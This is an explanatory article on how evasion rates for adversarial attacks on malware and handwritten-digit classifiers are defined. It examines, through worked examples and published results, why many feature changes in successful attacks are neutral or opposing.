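# Why aggregate evasion rates can overstate an adversarial attack's effectiveness against machine-learning classifiers

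## What does an evasion rate count?

A classifier is a computer program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "malware" or "benign" for a program file, or a digit from 0 to 9 for a scanned handwritten digit. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to an already trained classifier so that it returns a wrong label. The usual measure of how well such an attack works is the evasion rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers use it to rank attacks and to test defences. The rate counts wrong labels but doesn't show which alterations produced them. In studies of malware and image classifiers, many of the alterations in successful attacks had no effect or pushed the classifier back toward the right answer.

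### Features, scores and labels

A malware detector usually works on a list of numbers, called features, that software computes from a program file, rather than on the file itself. Version 3 of EMBER, a feature format widely used by malware researchers, produces 2,568 numbers per Windows file. The features described in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) include the file's size, its entropy (roughly, how random its bytes look), matches for 76 strings or string patterns, entries from its headers and details of its digital signature.

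The detector computes a score from the features, and a threshold turns the score into a label. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), for instance, every file with an EMBER score below 0.871 counted as benign. Somebody also has to decide each file's correct label. Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious when at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, and benign when none does on a rescan at least 30 days after its first upload to the scanning service VirusTotal.

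A digit recogniser has simpler features. Each image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is a greyscale grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values. A network trained on these images computes a score for each of the ten digits and returns the digit with the highest score. In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) trained such a network to more than 98% accuracy, then altered an image of a 9 that it had classified correctly. The network gave the altered image a score of 93% for 4 and 6% for 9.

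### What the attacker changes and knows

The input is a list of d feature values, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The attacker adds a perturbation, δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), and submits the sum, x' = x + δ. The perturbation is zero for every feature the attacker leaves unchanged. The attack succeeds when f(x') ≠ y, where f(x') is the label the classifier returns for x' and y is the true label. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) uses this notation, and later papers vary it only slightly.

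For an image, x + δ is literal addition, because the attacker slightly raises or lowers the brightness of pixels. For a program, the attacker can change features such as entropy only by editing the file. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines δ as a sequence of edits to the file itself and φ as the conversion of a file into features. The attack succeeds when f(φ(x)) is malware and f(φ(x + δ)) is benign, provided that the edited file still runs and still does its harm. Researchers call the real file or photograph the problem space and the list of numbers the feature space. A single edit in problem space, such as appending a block of text, can change many features at once.

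*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks on image classifiers, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong label. If a classifier labels a 7 as a 1, an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack aiming for a 3 has failed. The distinction disappears when a malware detector has only two labels, because malware that evades detection can only be labeled benign. It applies again in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), where the detector sorts benign software into several classes and the attacker tries to get malware assigned to a particular one. That study reports one rate for reaching any benign class and another for reaching the intended class, and the second cannot exceed the first.

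Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked the same type of malware detector both ways. Their white-box attack, which changed feature values directly, succeeded on every file. Their black-box attack, which edited actual programs and read only the detector's score, succeeded on 13% on average. The attacks differed in more than access, since the white-box attacker didn't have to produce a program that runs.

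### Three quantities under one name

Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 malware test files before an attack and 190 after it, and the 50 it missed at first stay missed. After the attack, the detector misses 810 files, but the attack caused only 760 of those misses.

An evasion rate can mean the drop in accuracy, here from 95% before the attack to 19% after it, or 76 percentage points. It can also mean the error rate after the attack, the share of all files that are now mislabeled (810 of 1,000, or 81%). The success rate counts only the 950 files that the detector caught before the attack, of which 760, or 80%, now pass as benign.

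The three figures are close here only because the detector missed few files before the attack and those files remained undetected afterward. An attack that changed nothing would still have an error rate of 5%, from the 50 files that the detector already missed. If the attack happened to make 10 of those 50 detectable, the accuracy drop and the error rate would each fall by one percentage point, while the success rate would not change.

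| Quantity | Counted over | Attack that changes nothing | The 50 stay missed | 10 of the 50 become detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | all 1,000 files | 0 points | 76 points | 75 points |
| Error rate after the attack | all 1,000 files | 5% | 81% | 80% |
| Success rate | the 950 first detected | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, state that accuracy after the attack equals accuracy before it times (1 − success rate). In the example, this gives 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The identity is exact in their experiments because they attack only inputs that the classifier first got right, so the attack cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one.

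When researchers attack every image, including those the classifier already gets wrong, some wrong answers become right. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) had only the attacked images in some cases, so they estimated the success rate by dividing the accuracy drop by an estimate of the starting accuracy. They checked this method on 36 image classifiers and 19 attacks for which they could also compute the true rate. The estimates were 3.09 points too low on average, because some images that a classifier had first got wrong were classified correctly after the attack. The effect can be much larger. In the MNIST experiment by Flek and colleagues, after the attack, the network correctly read about 80% of the digits it had first misread. That attack pushes an image away from the label the network first gave it, so it pushes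 a misread digit away from the wrong label.

The malware counts in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* show how much the three measures can differ. The detector caught 25,204 of 34,327 distinct malware files, and 23,239 of the detected files evaded it after modification, a success rate of 92.2%. Another 218 files went from missed to detected. If the remaining missed files stayed missed, the error rate over all 34,327 files is about 94%, and the accuracy drop is only about 67 points. A 67-point accuracy drop in one paper and a 92% success rate in another could therefore be the same result.

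Recent papers report different quantities. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes the most common measure for attacks on malware classifiers as the share of correctly detected malware that the attack then gets past the classifier. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, use the same definition for attacks on models that process sound and video. But *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) divides by all test signals, so its "success rate" is an error rate. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) likewise uses the proportion of all malware samples that are classified as benign. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, report accuracies instead of a success rate. The accuracy of their MNIST network fell from 98.63% to 60.20% under a one-step attack, and to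 32.47% under a repeated-step attack with the same limit on the change to each pixel.

A metric's name doesn't reliably show what it counts. Hrdonka and Jureček (2026), in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, compute their "Evasion Rate" after discarding the files that the detector already got wrong, while the "untargeted evasion rate" in *Learning to Look Benign* keeps all malware samples in the denominator. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar images, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" for the same measure. Even a single paper can report one result in different ways. Amich and Eshete tabulate one malware classifier's fall from 96% to 6.05% accuracy as an "aggregate evasion accuracy" of 89.95%, but their text calls it a 94% accuracy drop. The 94% could be either the error rate after the attack (93.95%) or the drop as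 a share of the starting accuracy (93.7%).

The choice of denominator can double a reported evasion rate. *Extending XReason* (2025) reports an attack on a network-traffic classifier that changed the label of 2,821 out of 8,853 samples (31.86%). Of the 3,058 samples that the classifier had first flagged as hostile, 2,044 passed as normal traffic after the attack (66.84%). The second rate is the relevant one for someone defending a network.

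Of the three, the success rate best isolates the attack's effect, but its denominator depends on the classifier. If a detector catches only the most blatant malware, the attack is tested on those files alone, and the detector may look more robust than a better one that also caught borderline files. Li and colleagues dealt with this by attacking only files that all nine of their detectors had caught. This left a small sample of the most confidently detected files, between 54 and 541 depending on the month and the threshold.

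### One or zero per input

Underneath, all three quantities do the same thing to each input. The error rate after the attack on N inputs is

(1/N) Σ 1[f(x'ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The success rate sums the same bracket over the inputs that were right at first and divides by their number. The accuracy drop subtracts one average of ones and zeros from another. The perturbation δ enters these formulas only through the final label, so two perturbations that lead to the same label are interchangeable.

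If two malware files both end up below the detector's threshold, each adds 1 to the evasion count, regardless of how many of the attacker's changes helped. The attacker might have changed three features in the first file, each change lowering the malware score, and forty in the second, where five changes lowered the score, twenty had no effect and fifteen raised it. The count also doesn't reflect how far the score moved. With a threshold of 0.871, a file whose score falls from 0.88 to 0.87 counts as a success, and one whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.88 counts as a failure, although the attack moved its score eleven times as far. The outcomes differ because of the margin, the distance between a file's starting score and the threshold.

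Some researchers add finer measures. Hrdonka and Jureček also report the average change in the detector's confidence, which captures the size of the shift. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) breaks success down by the number of bytes changed. These measures help, but both describe the perturbation as a whole and don't show how much each part contributed. Amich and Eshete argue that unless somebody examines the individual features, an aggregate rate can give a "false sense of evasion success".

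### Attributions

Amich and Eshete examine individual features using attributions, which come from research on explaining classifiers. An attribution is a number assigned to a feature for its contribution to one prediction. For a given label, a positive attribution means that the feature pushed the score toward that label, a negative one means that it pushed the score away, and zero means that it made no difference.

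For a very simple classifier, the weights give the attributions directly. If the score is w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, then the weight wᵢ gives the direction and strength of feature i's effect. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no single weight for each feature, so explanation methods have to estimate the attributions from the classifier's behaviour.

To do this for one input, LIME makes many variants of it by setting randomly chosen features to zero, and runs the classifier on each variant. It then fits a linear formula of the kind above to the results, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. The coefficients of that formula are the attributions. They describe the classifier's behaviour near this input, so a different file or image gets a different set.

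SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the score is the payout. Suppose a detector's score is 0.2 with neither of two features present, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.9 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 0.3, and adding it after B raises it by 0.6, so A's Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The increases for B are 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.25. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the scores with both features and with neither. With more features, the average covers every combination to which a feature could be added. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image give about 10²³⁶ combinations, so SHAP estimates the values instead. The version that Amich and Eshete describe samples variants much as LIME does and fits a linear formula to them, with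 weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

A digit recogniser has ten labels, so each image gets ten sets of feature attributions, one for each digit. Amich and Eshete show these for an image of a 9 that their network classified as an 8 after an attack. Most of the features had positive attributions relative to the label 8. But some of the pixels the attacker had changed also had positive attributions relative to the label 9, which means they made the network more likely to choose the correct label. The image still counts as a full evasion in the evasion rate.

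## How can an attack succeed when many of its changes do not help?

The attack on the 9 could succeed despite those pixels because the label depends only on the final scores, so a few strong changes that help the attack can outweigh many weaker ones that work against it.

### A file with ten changed features

Take a detector that adds up one contribution per feature and flags any file whose total is above 0. A malware file scores +2.0, so its margin is 2.0. An attack adds ten features to the file. Four of them lower the score by 0.9 each, three leave it where it was, and three raise it by 0.4 each:

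2.0 − (4 × 0.9) + (3 × 0) + (3 × 0.4) = −0.4

The classifier now labels the file benign, so the attack counts as a full evasion. But only four of the ten changes were helpful, meaning they moved the score toward a wrong label. Three were neutral, with no effect on the score, and three were opposing, meaning they moved it toward the true label.

| Changes applied | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | malware |
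| Two helpful | +0.2 | malware |
| Three helpful | −0.7 | benign |
| Three helpful, three opposing | +0.5 | malware |
| All ten | −0.4 | benign |

Three of the helpful changes alone would have been enough, and they would have lowered the score more than all ten did together. The fourth was necessary only to offset the changes that raised the score.

In general, the file evades this detector when H − O ≥ m, where H is the total amount by which the helpful changes lower the score, O is the total amount by which the opposing changes raise it, and m is the margin. The number of changes doesn't appear in this condition. Adding 90 more neutral features would reduce the helpful share from 40% to 4% but leave the score at −0.4. Two more opposing changes, however, would raise the score to +0.4, and the detector would flag the file again.

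The sum is this simple only because each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the other features' values. In most neural networks and tree-based detectors, the changes interact, so the effect of undoing one can depend on which others have already been undone.

### Searches that stop when the label flips

Some attacks keep unhelpful changes because they never undo them. For their malware experiments, Amich and Eshete assumed an attacker who knows which features the classifier uses but not how it works. They changed a malware file's features step by step until the classifier labeled it benign. One of their two malware datasets represents each file as a list of 1,549 yes-or-no features that record what the program did in a test environment, such as which system functions it called. The attack could switch a feature from absent to present, but not the reverse.

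A search of this kind stops when the label changes, and everything it added before then stays in the file. Suppose it tries the example's three neutral and three opposing features first. The score rises from 2.0 to 3.2, then the four helpful features lower it to 2.3, 1.4, 0.5 and finally −0.4, where the search stops with all ten features in the file. If it had tried the helpful features first, it would have stopped after three. An attacker who can read the score could drop each change that fails to lower it, but one who sees only the label usually can't tell which changes help, because most single changes don't alter the label.

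Amich and Eshete added random noise only to the background of the digit images. They wanted to study the link between changes and errors rather than minimize the changes, so they chose methods that were convenient and succeeded at evasion.

Random noise is an inefficient way to change a classifier's score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that noise equally likely to raise or lower each pixel has an expected effect of zero on a weighted sum of pixels. Such noise often has essentially no effect, and in many cases it makes the input easier to classify.

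An attack can succeed even when many of its changes do not help, provided the margin is small. For example, if all 784 pixels of an image have equal influence on the score, and noise moves each one up or down by the same amount at random, then on average 392 changes help the attack and 392 oppose it. The split will usually be somewhat uneven, and 406 helpful changes against 378 opposing ones is only one standard deviation from the average. The net shift in the score then equals that of 28 helpful changes. If that shift exceeds the margin, the label flips, even though 48% of the changes opposed it. An attack that moved all 784 pixels in the helpful direction would shift the score 28 times as far.

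### Limits that let every pixel move

Attacks on image classifiers usually work under a limit, ε, on how far each pixel may move. The limit doesn't restrict how many pixels move, so a useless change costs the attacker nothing. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the full allowance everywhere. It computes the slope of the network's loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, with respect to each pixel. It then keeps only the sign of each slope:

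δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where J is the loss and ∇ₓ J is the list of slopes. A pixel in an empty corner, with a slope barely different from zero, moves as far as one in the middle of the digit. Many of the changes can therefore be close to neutral. A limit on the number of changed features works differently, because each useless change then takes the place of a useful one.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, tested how many signs have to be right. They took 1,000 images from each of three standard collections and counted only those that the networks classified correctly before the attack. They used the correct sign for the 30% of pixel values with the steepest slopes and a random sign for the rest, so about half of the rest, or 35% of all the values, moved the wrong way. The networks still misclassified roughly 70% of the counted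 images.

The reason is the same as in the ten-feature sum. The random 70% roughly cancels out, leaving the push from the 30% that went the right way. Because those values have the steepest slopes, they account for at least 30% of the push that a fully correct perturbation would give, and that was enough for most of the images. "Wrong" here means against the slope at the original image, which isn't quite the same as having raised the true label's score in the end. The tolerance for wrong changes also depended on the type of limit. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of each pixel's change, the misclassification rates on two of the three collections were much lower.

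### Curved scores and clipped values

A slope describes the effect of a very small change, but attacks make larger ones. Suppose that raising a feature by t gives a malware score of 2 − 4t + 5t². The slope at t = 0 is −4, so a small increase lowers the score. The score reaches its minimum of 1.2 at t = 0.4 and then rises. An attacker who follows the slope and takes a full step of t = 1 raises the score from 2 to 3, so the change works against the attack.

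*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared a one-step attack on large photograph classifiers with a repeated-step attack, which recomputes the slopes after each step. Against an ordinary network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that the repeated-step attack found. Against a network of the same design whose training had included one-step attacks, it reached only 7%. The second network's loss curved sharply around each image, so the local slope was a poor guide to the loss farther away. A flat loss doesn't explain the attack's failure, because this network's slopes were steeper on average.

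The two attacks also moved the pixels in quite different directions. Tramèr and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and found 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the specially trained one. These figures don't count opposing changes, because two very different perturbations can both work. The error rates are more informative. Perturbations computed on a different network gave the specially trained network an error rate of about 36%, compared with about 27% for those computed from its own slopes.

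*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same kind of overshoot in "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained against one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. After that, a smaller step can do more damage than the largest allowed step in the same direction. Taking several small steps reduces the problem, which is probably why the repeated-step attack by Hummel and colleagues lowered accuracy much more than their one-step attack under the same limit.

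Changes can also have little or no effect because a feature can take only a limited range of values. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that pixel values in an ordinary 8-bit image must stay between 0 and 255, so attacks clip them, replacing any value outside the range with the nearest allowed one. If an attack adds 10 to a pixel at 250, the pixel rises by only 5, and a pixel already at 255 does not change. *EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) describes how repeated-step attacks clip after every step, both to stay within the allowed range and to keep each pixel close to its original value.

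Clipping can shrink or cancel a change, but it can't reverse its direction. It leads to an opposing change only when pixels interact. For example, two changes might lower the score together, but if clipping cancels one, the other might raise the score by itself. Researchers who count every pixel the attack tried to move will count a cancelled change as neutral, while those who compare the original and altered images won't count it at all. The difference can be large for handwritten digits, because most of the background is already at the lowest value and can't get any darker.

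### Side-effect features

Someone who edits a real program has less control over its features than someone who sets pixel values in an image. Suppose an attacker wants an Android app to contain a particular web address, because the detector associates that address with benign apps. The app must still work, so the address may need other code around it, and that code has features of its own. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls these side-effect features. In the paper's notation, the whole perturbation to the original features x is δ* + η, where δ* is the planned change and η is the side effects.

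The attacker chooses δ* to lower the malware score, but the side effects η depend on what the program needs in order to work. Pierazzi and colleagues note that side effects follow no particular direction, so they can raise or lower the score. An attacker generally cannot predict them, because the same code can have different side effects in different programs.

Their own attack copies pieces of code from benign apps into malware, in places where the code never runs. They chose each piece because it contained a feature that the detector treats as a sign of a benign app. A piece could still raise the malware score overall if the code around that feature looked malicious enough, and they discarded such pieces. They tested each piece's total effect on the score, so a piece with one strong helpful feature and several weaker opposing ones would pass. A single edit can therefore mix helpful and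 opposing features, as in the ten-feature example. The attack evaded both detectors in the study with every app it managed to build.

The side effects can outnumber the planned changes. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on 100 malicious apps after fixing a fault that had prevented nearly all of them from building. They used the same two detectors, Drebin and Sec-SVM. Drebin adds up weights for yes-or-no features such as permissions and web addresses, and Sec-SVM is a hardened version of it.

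| Average number of changed features | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Expected before the code was copied | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Found in the finished apps | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| Needed when features could be set directly | 1.0 | 6.2 |

The attack's estimate already accounted for side effects within the copied pieces. The additional changes came from supporting code that the copying tool imported, and they made up about three quarters of the total on Drebin and half on Sec-SVM. All the finished apps evaded detection. Scano and colleagues didn't separate the additional changes that helped evasion from those that didn't, so some may have helped, but the last row shows that the attack needed few of them. Much of the excess was avoidable, because their own attack, which makes smaller edits, evaded both detectors with about as few changes as setting the features directly.

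Side effects matter less in some fields than in others. Pierazzi and colleagues say they are zero for attacks on images and sound, and close to zero for PDF files. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes them in network traffic, where altered packets must obey their own constraints.

The way a detector computes its features can cause side effects too. Suppose one feature is the share of a file's bytes that are zero. In a 1,000-byte file with 100 zero bytes, that share is 10%. If an attacker appends 1,000 bytes of ordinary text, the share drops to 5%, although every zero byte is still there. The shares of other byte values also shift, including some that had made the file look benign.

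Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) avoided this in one part of the malware detector described in *Against All Odds* by using absolute counts instead of shares. They also built that part so that a higher count can only raise the malware score or leave it unchanged. Any feature an attacker adds is therefore neutral or opposing, and an attack that only adds features cannot succeed against that part. Such models generally detect less malware, so they combined this one with several others.

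### When every change helps

Opposing changes are not inevitable. In a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, the slope for each feature is its weight, wᵢ, however far the feature moves. To lower the score, a one-step gradient-sign attack sets δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ). Each change then contributes

wᵢδᵢ = −ε|wᵢ|,

which is never above zero. Every feature with a non-zero weight moves the right way, unless clipping holds it in place. There are no opposing changes, and the only neutral ones are to features with a weight of zero.

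Goodfellow and colleagues showed that small changes to many pixels can add up to a successful attack. They trained logistic regression, a linear model that turns a weighted sum of pixel values into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A one-step attack that could move each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.02, such a step shifts the weighted sum by an average of only 0.005 per pixel, but by 3.92 in total.

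When there are more than two labels, even in a linear model, whether a change helps can depend on which wrong label the attacker wants. A linear digit recogniser has a separate set of weights for each of the ten digits, and Goodfellow and colleagues observe that one perturbation usually can't align with all of them. For example, darkening a pixel might make a 9 look more like a 4 and less like an 8.

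Even when every change helps, some can contribute far more than others. Suppose a linear detector gives one feature a weight of 5 and nine others a weight of 0.1 each. Moving all ten by 1 in the right direction lowers the score by 5.9, and the first feature accounts for 5.0 of that. If the margin is 4, the other nine changes are unnecessary. The image networks that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly examined were more even, with slopes of broadly similar size across the pixels. Drebin is closer to this example. In the test by Scano and colleagues, evading it took an average of 1.0 changed features, so one well-chosen feature was enough for nearly every app. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, and evading it took about six.

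## What share of the feature changes helped in malware and digit classifiers?

Amich and Eshete counted the helpful and opposing changes in attacks on eight classifiers, seven for malware and one for handwritten digits. On average, 36% of the changes to an attacked input opposed the attack, ranging from 5% for one malware classifier to 61% for another. They didn't publish the average share of changes that helped, only the share of inputs in which most changes helped, so the average share that helped can only be given as a range.

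### Four measures

After each attack, Amich and Eshete ran an explanation method on the altered input and checked the sign of each changed feature's attribution. If the attack changed P features, pos(y) is the number of those features that push the classifier toward a given label y, and neg(y) is the number that push it away. A feature with an attribution of zero is neutral and counts toward neither.

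Their first measure is per-sample perturbation precision, or PSPP. For a classifier with k labels,

PSPP = ½ · [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ pos(y)/P + neg(y_true)/P ],

where y_true is the correct label and the sum runs over the k − 1 wrong ones. The first term is the share of changed features that push toward a wrong label, averaged over all the wrong labels. The other term is the share that push away from the correct label. PSPP is the average of these two terms, so it lies between 0 and 1.

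Per-sample perturbation error, or PSPE, is the share of changed features that push toward the correct label:

PSPE = pos(y_true)/P.

With only two labels, PSPP becomes simpler. A feature that pushes a malware detector toward "benign" pushes it equally hard away from "malware", so the two terms are equal and PSPP is just the share of changes that helped. For the ten-feature file in the previous section, with four helpful, three neutral and three opposing changes, this gives

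PSPP = ½ · (4/10 + 4/10) = 0.4

PSPE = 3/10 = 0.3

The three neutral changes make up the remaining 0.3.

The other two measures describe a whole set of N attacked inputs. The high-correlation rate, or HCR, is the share of inputs that evade the classifier and have a PSPP above 0.5. The average perturbation error, or APE, is the mean PSPE:

HCR = (number of inputs with f(x') ≠ y_true and PSPP > 0.5) / N

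APE = (1/N) · Σ PSPE

Despite the name, HCR doesn't involve a correlation coefficient. When there are two labels, it is the share of inputs that evaded the classifier with more than half of their changes helping. Here is how it works for four invented malware files, the first of which is the ten-feature example:

| File | Evades? | PSPP | PSPE | Counts toward HCR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.4 | 0.3 | no |
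| B | yes | 0.8 | 0.1 | yes |
| C | no | 0.7 | 0.2 | no |
| D | yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | no |

Only file B meets both conditions, so HCR is 25%. APE is the average of the four PSPE values, or 35%.

APE gives every input the same weight, however many changes it contains. For example, if an attack makes two changes to one file, one of them opposing, and 98 changes to another, none of them opposing, APE is 25%, although only one of the 100 changes worked against the attack. An APE of 36% therefore means that the percentage of opposing changes per input averaged 36%. The percentage across all changes could be very different.

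All four measures also leave out the size of each effect. In the ten-feature file, the helpful changes lowered the score by 3.6 in total and the opposing ones raised it by 1.2. Three quarters of the movement favoured the attacker, but a PSPP of 0.4 puts the file in the low-correlation group.

### The classifiers and the attacks

Amich and Eshete built CuckooTrace, the first of their three datasets, from 40,000 Windows programs, half malware and half benign. Of its 1,549 yes-or-no features, described in the previous section, 80 concern calls to system functions, 559 concern system files and 910 concern the code libraries the program loaded. Amich and Eshete trained the classifiers on 60% of the programs, used 25% to fit the explanation models, and kept the remaining 6,000 for the attack.

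They trained five classifiers on this data. Two were a multilayer perceptron, which is a basic neural network, and logistic regression, the linear model described earlier. The other three were a decision tree, which reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no tests, and two collections of such trees, called a random forest and extra trees.

The second dataset was version 2 of EMBER, which has 2,351 features per file, all computed without running the file. It comes with a trained LightGBM classifier, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They attacked that classifier and a deep neural network of their own, using 100,000 files. For MNIST, they trained a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images.

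The attacks were the simple ones from the previous section, which added to a malware file's features step by step or put random noise in the background of a digit. On EMBER, they also kept each value within its allowed range, so a file size, for example, stayed positive. The attacks altered malware only in feature space, so the results don't show whether anyone could build working programs with those features.

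They computed the attributions with LIME for the seven malware classifiers, because earlier comparisons had found that it performed best on security data. For the digits, they used a version of SHAP made for deep networks. All the results depend on these methods getting the attributions' signs right, which isn't guaranteed. For instance, *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that in one form of SHAP, the attribution of a feature the classifier never uses can change sign when the data distribution changes.

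### What they found

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | HCR | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Multilayer perceptron | 96% | 6.05% | 34.56% | 32.96% |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 95% | 21.75% | 34.96% | 38.92% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 96% | 18.61% | 36.09% | 60.73% |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 66.85% | 37.86% |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 96% | 16.27% | 33.41% | 54.62% |
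| EMBER | LightGBM | 97.3% | 56.06% | 95.03% | 7.47% |
| EMBER | Deep neural network | 93% | 12.08% | 96.72% | 4.89% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.4% | 33.1% | 44.31% | 49.40% |

Amich and Eshete lead with averages over all eight classifiers, an HCR of 55% and an APE of 36%, but neither average describes any of the three datasets well. The five CuckooTrace classifiers average 41% HCR and 45% APE. The two EMBER classifiers average 96% HCR and 6% APE, and the digit network has 44% HCR and 49% APE.

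The overall averages also depend on the weighting. CuckooTrace supplies five of the eight classifiers, so it dominates a simple average, but giving each dataset equal weight changes the figures only a little, to 60% and 34%. Giving each attacked input equal weight changes them much more, because EMBER is so much larger. The average opposing share then falls to about 14%, assuming that half of the files set aside for the malware attacks were malware and that the digit attack used all 10,000 MNIST test images.

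The average share of changes that helped was between about 20% and 55% for the average CuckooTrace classifier, and between about 48% and 94% for EMBER. The upper limits come from APE. For a two-label classifier, the helpful, neutral and opposing shares add up to 100%, so the helpful share can be at most 100% minus APE. HCR gives rough lower limits. For CuckooTrace, more than half of the changes helped in 41% of files, so the average over all files must be above 20%, even if no change helped in the rest. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of about 48% for EMBER.

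The random forest is the clearest case of an attack that succeeded even though most of its changes didn't help. At most 39% of the changes in the average file helped, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 96% to below 19%. A few strong changes probably outweighed many weaker ones, as in the ten-feature file, although the published figures don't include the size of each effect.

The type of classifier can't explain most of the difference between the two malware datasets. The opposing share was 33% for the neural network on CuckooTrace and 5% for the one on EMBER. For the collections of trees, it was 55% and 61% on CuckooTrace and 7% on EMBER. Amich and Eshete conclude that features computed from the file itself are more sensitive to individual changes than features recorded while a program runs. That may be right, but the attacks also differed, since an attacker on CuckooTrace could only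 switch features on, while the EMBER attack changed numbers such as a file's size.

How the measures use attributions may also have lowered the EMBER figures. An attribution describes a feature's value in the altered input, and LIME estimates it by comparing that value with zero. This works well for CuckooTrace, where every changed feature was zero before the attack. But if an attack increases an EMBER file's size from 1,000 to 1,200 kilobytes, LIME compares 1,200 with zero, whereas the attack's effect is the difference between 1,200 and 1,000. If large files generally look benign to the detector, but the extra 200 kilobytes made this one look slightly more malicious, the measures count this opposing change as helpful.

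For the digits, the opposing share of 49% is close to the even split that one would expect from random noise.

Amich and Eshete also treat a high opposing share as a sign of robustness, and call the random forest the most robust of the eight when judged by individual changes. But the opposing share seems a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because the attack still got most malware past the random forest, while LightGBM, with one of the lowest opposing shares, kept the highest accuracy. An opposing change may only show that the attacker chose badly, and a better attacker could leave it out.

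### Low precision without opposing changes

Since the average HCR is 55%, Amich and Eshete describe the other 45% of inputs as only loosely correlated with the changes made to them. They say that the 0.5 threshold separates inputs with more positive changes from those with more negative ones. That would be true if every change were either helpful or opposing. Once some changes are neutral, PSPP can be low even if nothing pushed the wrong way:

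| Helpful | Neutral | Opposing | PSPP | PSPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

All three files fall below the threshold, but opposing changes outnumber helpful ones only in the last. In the first file, six changes neither helped nor hurt the attack. HCR doesn't distinguish between these cases, so "45% loosely correlated" means that 45% of the inputs fell below the threshold, not that 45% of the inputs had mostly opposing changes or that 45% of the changes pushed the wrong way.

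The study contains one real case like the first row. In a follow-up experiment, Amich and Eshete used attributions to choose which features to change, and every attacked file then evaded the extra-trees classifier. HCR was 48.11%, so about 52% of the files had a PSPP of 0.5 or less, but APE was only 1.21%. Even if all the opposing changes were in that 52%, they made up only 2.3% of the changes in those files on average, so nearly half or more of the changes there must have been neutral. The 1.21% may be a misprint, since the random forest's APE in the same experiment was 51.31%, but the average reduction of 20 percentage points that they report is correct only if the figure is 1.21%.

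The random forest in the main experiment is the opposite case. If its HCR and APE cover the same files, 36% of the files had a PSPP above 0.5 and therefore a PSPE below 0.5. For the average to reach 60.73%, the remaining files must have had an average PSPE of at least 67%, so most changes in those files pushed toward the correct label. For the other CuckooTrace classifiers, the published averages don't show how much of the low precision came from neutral changes and how much from opposing ones.

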